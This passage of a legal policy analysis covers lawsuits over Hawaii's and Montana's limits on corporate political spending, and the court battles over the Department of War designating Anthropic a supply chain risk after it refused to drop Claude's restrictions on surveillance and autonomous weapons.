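In *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that government officials can't decide who takes part in public debate and that Hawaii is silencing organisations formed elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* (2026) reports that Anne Lopez, Hawaii's attorney general at the time, warned before the bill passed that applying the law to out-of-state companies could violate the Commerce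 Clause, which limits how far states can interfere with business across state lines. Many free speech advocates and labour unions also oppose laws of this kind.

The challengers to Montana's initiative are the Frontier Institute (a conservative think tank), its advocacy arm, two family policy groups and the state Republican Party. Kendall Cotton, who runs the Frontier Institute, fears that a nonprofit could lose its legal status over a Facebook post about a local tax, according to Hansen in *Lawsuit challenges newly passed initiative to limit corporations' political spending*. The party says that it would lose corporate donations and might have to stop sending its newsletter. The concern about the newsletter may be exaggerated if the party counts as a political committee, because the initiative does not restrict committees' lawful activities.

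Small organisations have a stronger complaint. Thomas (2026), in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana Anti-Dark Money Initiative Days After Voters Approve It*, reports that the Kalispell Chamber of Commerce worried it couldn't support measures like the town's 2025 high school levy. An AI safety nonprofit would have the same problem with a ballot measure on AI. Its members could form a committee and donate their own money, but the nonprofit probably couldn't pay its staff to help or lend the committee its mailing list, since both have value. A rich founder on the other side could still fund a campaign personally.

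Backers reply that the laws apply to everyone equally and leave individuals free to speak. Jarrett Keohokalole, one of Act 11's main authors, says it concerns organisations "using state-granted powers to influence our elections", not individual voices, according to Aloha State Daily's *State Sen. Jarrett Keohokalole reactions to Act 11 lawsuit* (2026). Jeff Mangan, who led the Montana campaign, has argued that businesses could still educate the public about local issues but couldn't use company funds to campaign, according to Jamba's *Federal lawsuit challenges Montana's new I-194 before Jan. 1*. On his reading, a company could post an explanation of what a levy would cost each household but couldn't tell people to vote no. It is less clear whether it could call the levy wasteful.

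Moore acknowledged to Bloomberg Government that the laws wouldn't stop billionaires such as Elon Musk from spending on elections, but he said the billionaires would have to spend openly instead of through shell companies.

Hawaii's legislators also compared their law to the federal rule that charities can't campaign for candidates, which courts upheld because charities receive tax benefits. The comparison is incomplete because the Supreme Court has allowed limits on lobbying by tax-exempt groups partly on the ground that they could lobby through a separate affiliate. Under Act 11, an affiliated nonprofit would face the same ban unless it existed only for politics.

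Legal scholars disagree about whether the theory can survive. Ilya Shapiro calls it "too cute" and says it makes people give up free speech to form a corporation, which would be an unconstitutional condition. Daniel Greenwood of Hofstra University thinks the unconstitutional conditions doctrine makes little sense in corporate law, because states have always decided what corporations may do. He thinks Montana's best chance is to make the law clearly about Montana corporations, but the initiative also covers out-of-state corporations.

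Moore is betting that the Supreme Court would rather accept the theory than reject it outright, because rejecting it could cast doubt on every state's power to define its corporations. He compares that to "drinking a glass of cyanide". But the justices could avoid this problem by ruling only that a state may not withhold the power to speak about elections. Lower courts have less freedom because they must follow *Citizens United*.

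### Where the suits stand

Judge Leslie Kobayashi is handling both Hawaii cases. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by a group that supports the law, reports that on 13 October she heard the Grassroot Institute's request to block the Act, along with the state's motion to dismiss the case. In the U.S. Chamber's case, she cancelled a hearing set for 19 November and will rule based on the written arguments. She hadn't ruled on either request by 13 November.

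Lopez's office defended Act 11 in court after warning that the law would be hard to defend. Governor Josh Green decided not to reappoint her when her term ended on 7 December. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, Fukumoto (2026) urges state senators to ask Green's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the law.

Opponents of Montana's initiative sued on election night, 18 minutes before AP called the result. They want a judge to block it before it takes effect on 1 January. The state's Republican attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has to defend it, although he rejected an earlier version that would have amended the state constitution.

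Business groups had tried to keep the initiative off the ballot. In April 2026 the Montana Supreme Court said it was too early to decide their broader constitutional objections. Moore says the ruling was the first to agree explicitly that changing corporations' powers differs from restricting their rights. In a dispute over the wording of a companion measure, the court also criticised Knudsen for using "powers" to mean "rights", according to Missoula Current. Those rulings help Moore, but they concerned ballot procedure, and the new case is in federal court.

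A ruling in Michigan is a bad sign for both laws. On 2 December a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from treating the Mackinac Center as a political committee under Proposal 2, according to CBS News' *Federal judge grants temporary restraining order to Mackinac Center against Proposal 2*. The judge found that even Proposal 2's disclosure rules were probably too broad. His order doesn't bind judges in Hawaii or Montana, but those states are defending outright bans on spending, which usually have to pass a harder test than disclosure rules do. The Institute for Free Speech represents the Mackinac Center as well as the Grassroot Institute and the Montana challengers.

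## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government penalised Anthropic for refusing its terms, and courts in California and Washington disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. Anthropic generally favours AI regulation, and the government wanted it to remove safety limits, not add them. But the dispute shows what can happen to a developer that resists the government, and the lawsuits have made public emails and memos that would normally stay private.

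### The demand and the refusal

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

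In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

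On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as their own accounting.

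### The two designations

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. The table draws on the California order and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
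| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Effect on Anthropic | No role in contracts for national security systems | No Claude in the department's systems or in contractors' work for it |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (Washington, 25 September) |

The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

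### The commercial harm

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express concern about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that the billions are the company's own estimate, not damages set by a court.

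The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing. The growth is weak evidence of the effects of Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, because a judge suspended both after less than four weeks. But the designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force, so Anthropic could evidently survive the loss of the department's business, though a smaller developer might not.

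### The California ruling and the test for retaliation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

A company that claims retaliation has to show that:

- the First Amendment protects what it did;
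- the government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from doing it again;
- the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

Lin found that Anthropic had met the test. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the measures, and Michael had complained in his memo about its statements to the press. The department had worked with Anthropic under similar restrictions for two years and given it a high security clearance. No official had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

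The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. But its lawyers also said the department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the term wouldn't have removed the risk, which makes it hard to believe that the refusal alone caused the designation.

When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts use a test that is more lenient toward the government and weighs a person's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin thought this test didn't apply, because a customer can stop buying from a company but can't order other businesses to shun it. She added that the government would lose even under that test.

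Lin also ruled that section 3252 didn't cover Anthropic and that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond before punishing it. An earlier hearing might have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, because Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. But she left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

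### *NRA v. Vullo*

Lin cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) to reject the government's claim that a business dispute couldn't involve protected speech. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, had accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it after a school shooting in Florida. According to the NRA, she suggested to the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

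The Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's lawsuit go ahead. It held that officials may not coerce private companies into cutting ties with a group to punish or suppress the group's views. Officials may still criticise the group and prosecute real violations of the law.

Hegseth openly ordered contractors not to do business with Anthropic, which was more direct than the pressure the NRA alleged in *Vullo*. The case would matter even more if officials had acted in private, because an AI developer depends on cloud providers, chip suppliers and banks, and a regulator who wanted to punish it could quietly warn any of them.

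### The ruling in Washington

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

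In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, even if the company did so openly and in good faith. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited cases in which Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. He also thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards made the process fair enough.

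Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts disagreed about the evidence as well as the law. Katsas thought Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its contract through training, so a defence system might fail when soldiers needed it. Lin found that the restrictions on the department's version were purely contractual, and that the government's complaints about refusals involved a commercial model at a health agency. Katsas's worry is more plausible for future models than for the one the department already had, although the department tests each new model before using it.

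The courts also ruled on different measures. The exclusion Katsas upheld is fairly close to a customer's decision not to buy a product. The measures Lin struck down included a ban on unrelated business, which is much harder to explain except as punishment.

Neither ruling has been reversed, and the two sides haven't settled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors can't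 use Claude in their work for the department but can use it elsewhere.

### The case for the department

The department's best argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. If an air-defence system relies on Claude, commanders need to know that Claude won't refuse an order. Michael said Anthropic had told the department it would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology the military depends on.

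This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the department could do. It may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work. But it doesn't explain why Trump barred Claude from agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The department also seems to have trusted Claude more than its own label implied. It kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

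Michael still defends the label. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic wouldn't let the department use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations.

### Refusing, criticising and lobbying

The rulings give companies different amounts of protection from government punishment for declining a contract, criticising policy in public and lobbying against a rule.

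Declining a contract gets the least legal protection. Both courts accept that the department can stop buying from a company that rejects its terms, and the D.C. Circuit also lets it keep the company's product out of contractors' military work. Lin's ruling limits the penalties for refusal, but mainly because of section 3252 and the right to a fair procedure. She didn't hold that refusing a contract is itself protected speech.

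Public criticism gets much more protection. Lin treated Amodei's statements as speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly. The D.C. Circuit said the government hadn't punished Anthropic for criticism, but it didn't say that doing so would be legal. A company therefore has to prove why officials acted, which is difficult if they are careful about what they say. In another 2026 case, a federal appeals court rejected a retaliation claim by a government employees' union because the executive order it challenged had a legitimate security purpose and no hostile language. If Trump and Hegseth had posted nothing and Michael had left the press out of his memo, Anthropic's case would have been much weaker.

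Neither court decided whether the government had punished Anthropic for lobbying. Anthropic also claimed retaliation for petitioning the government, but Lin didn't need to rule on that claim. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei told staff that the department disfavoured the company partly because it supported AI regulation. The court papers contain little other evidence for his view. Still, lobbying is both speech and petitioning, so a court would almost certainly find that it meets the first part of the retaliation test.

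### Penalties for opposing safety requirements

Some penalties for resisting AI safety requirements would have a strong legal basis. A government can fine a developer that breaks a safety rule, because the fine punishes conduct, not speech. An agency can also require its AI suppliers to accept independent audits, and it can buy from someone else if a developer refuses. A condition that restricted lobbying with a company's own money would be unconstitutional, but an audit requirement doesn't raise the same problem because it concerns the product.

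A secretary who favoured strict safeguards might also try to use the 2018 law against a developer that refused to install them. But training a model to decline tasks fits the word "manipulate" better than refusing to change it does, so the law may be easier to use against companies that add safeguards than against those that omit them.

A penalty for lobbying or campaigning against a safety bill would fail if the company could prove the motive, but it could still work as a threat. If a developer sees a 1 percent chance that opposing a bill will cost it $2 billion in business, its expected loss is $20 million, more than three times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. An informal threat could therefore discourage lobbying much more than Senator Warren's tax would, without any vote in Congress.

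Officials could also use such a threat against any position they disliked, including support for regulation. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials say that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that TechNet and CCIA, which have opposed several AI safety bills, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it.

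A legislature that wanted to penalise resistance could reduce this danger by listing the punishable acts in the statute, excluding speech, lobbying and lawsuits, and requiring a hearing before any penalty. It could also forbid officials from extending a penalty to a company's other customers. These safeguards would slow the government in an emergency, so the law might let an agency suspend a product briefly before the hearing.
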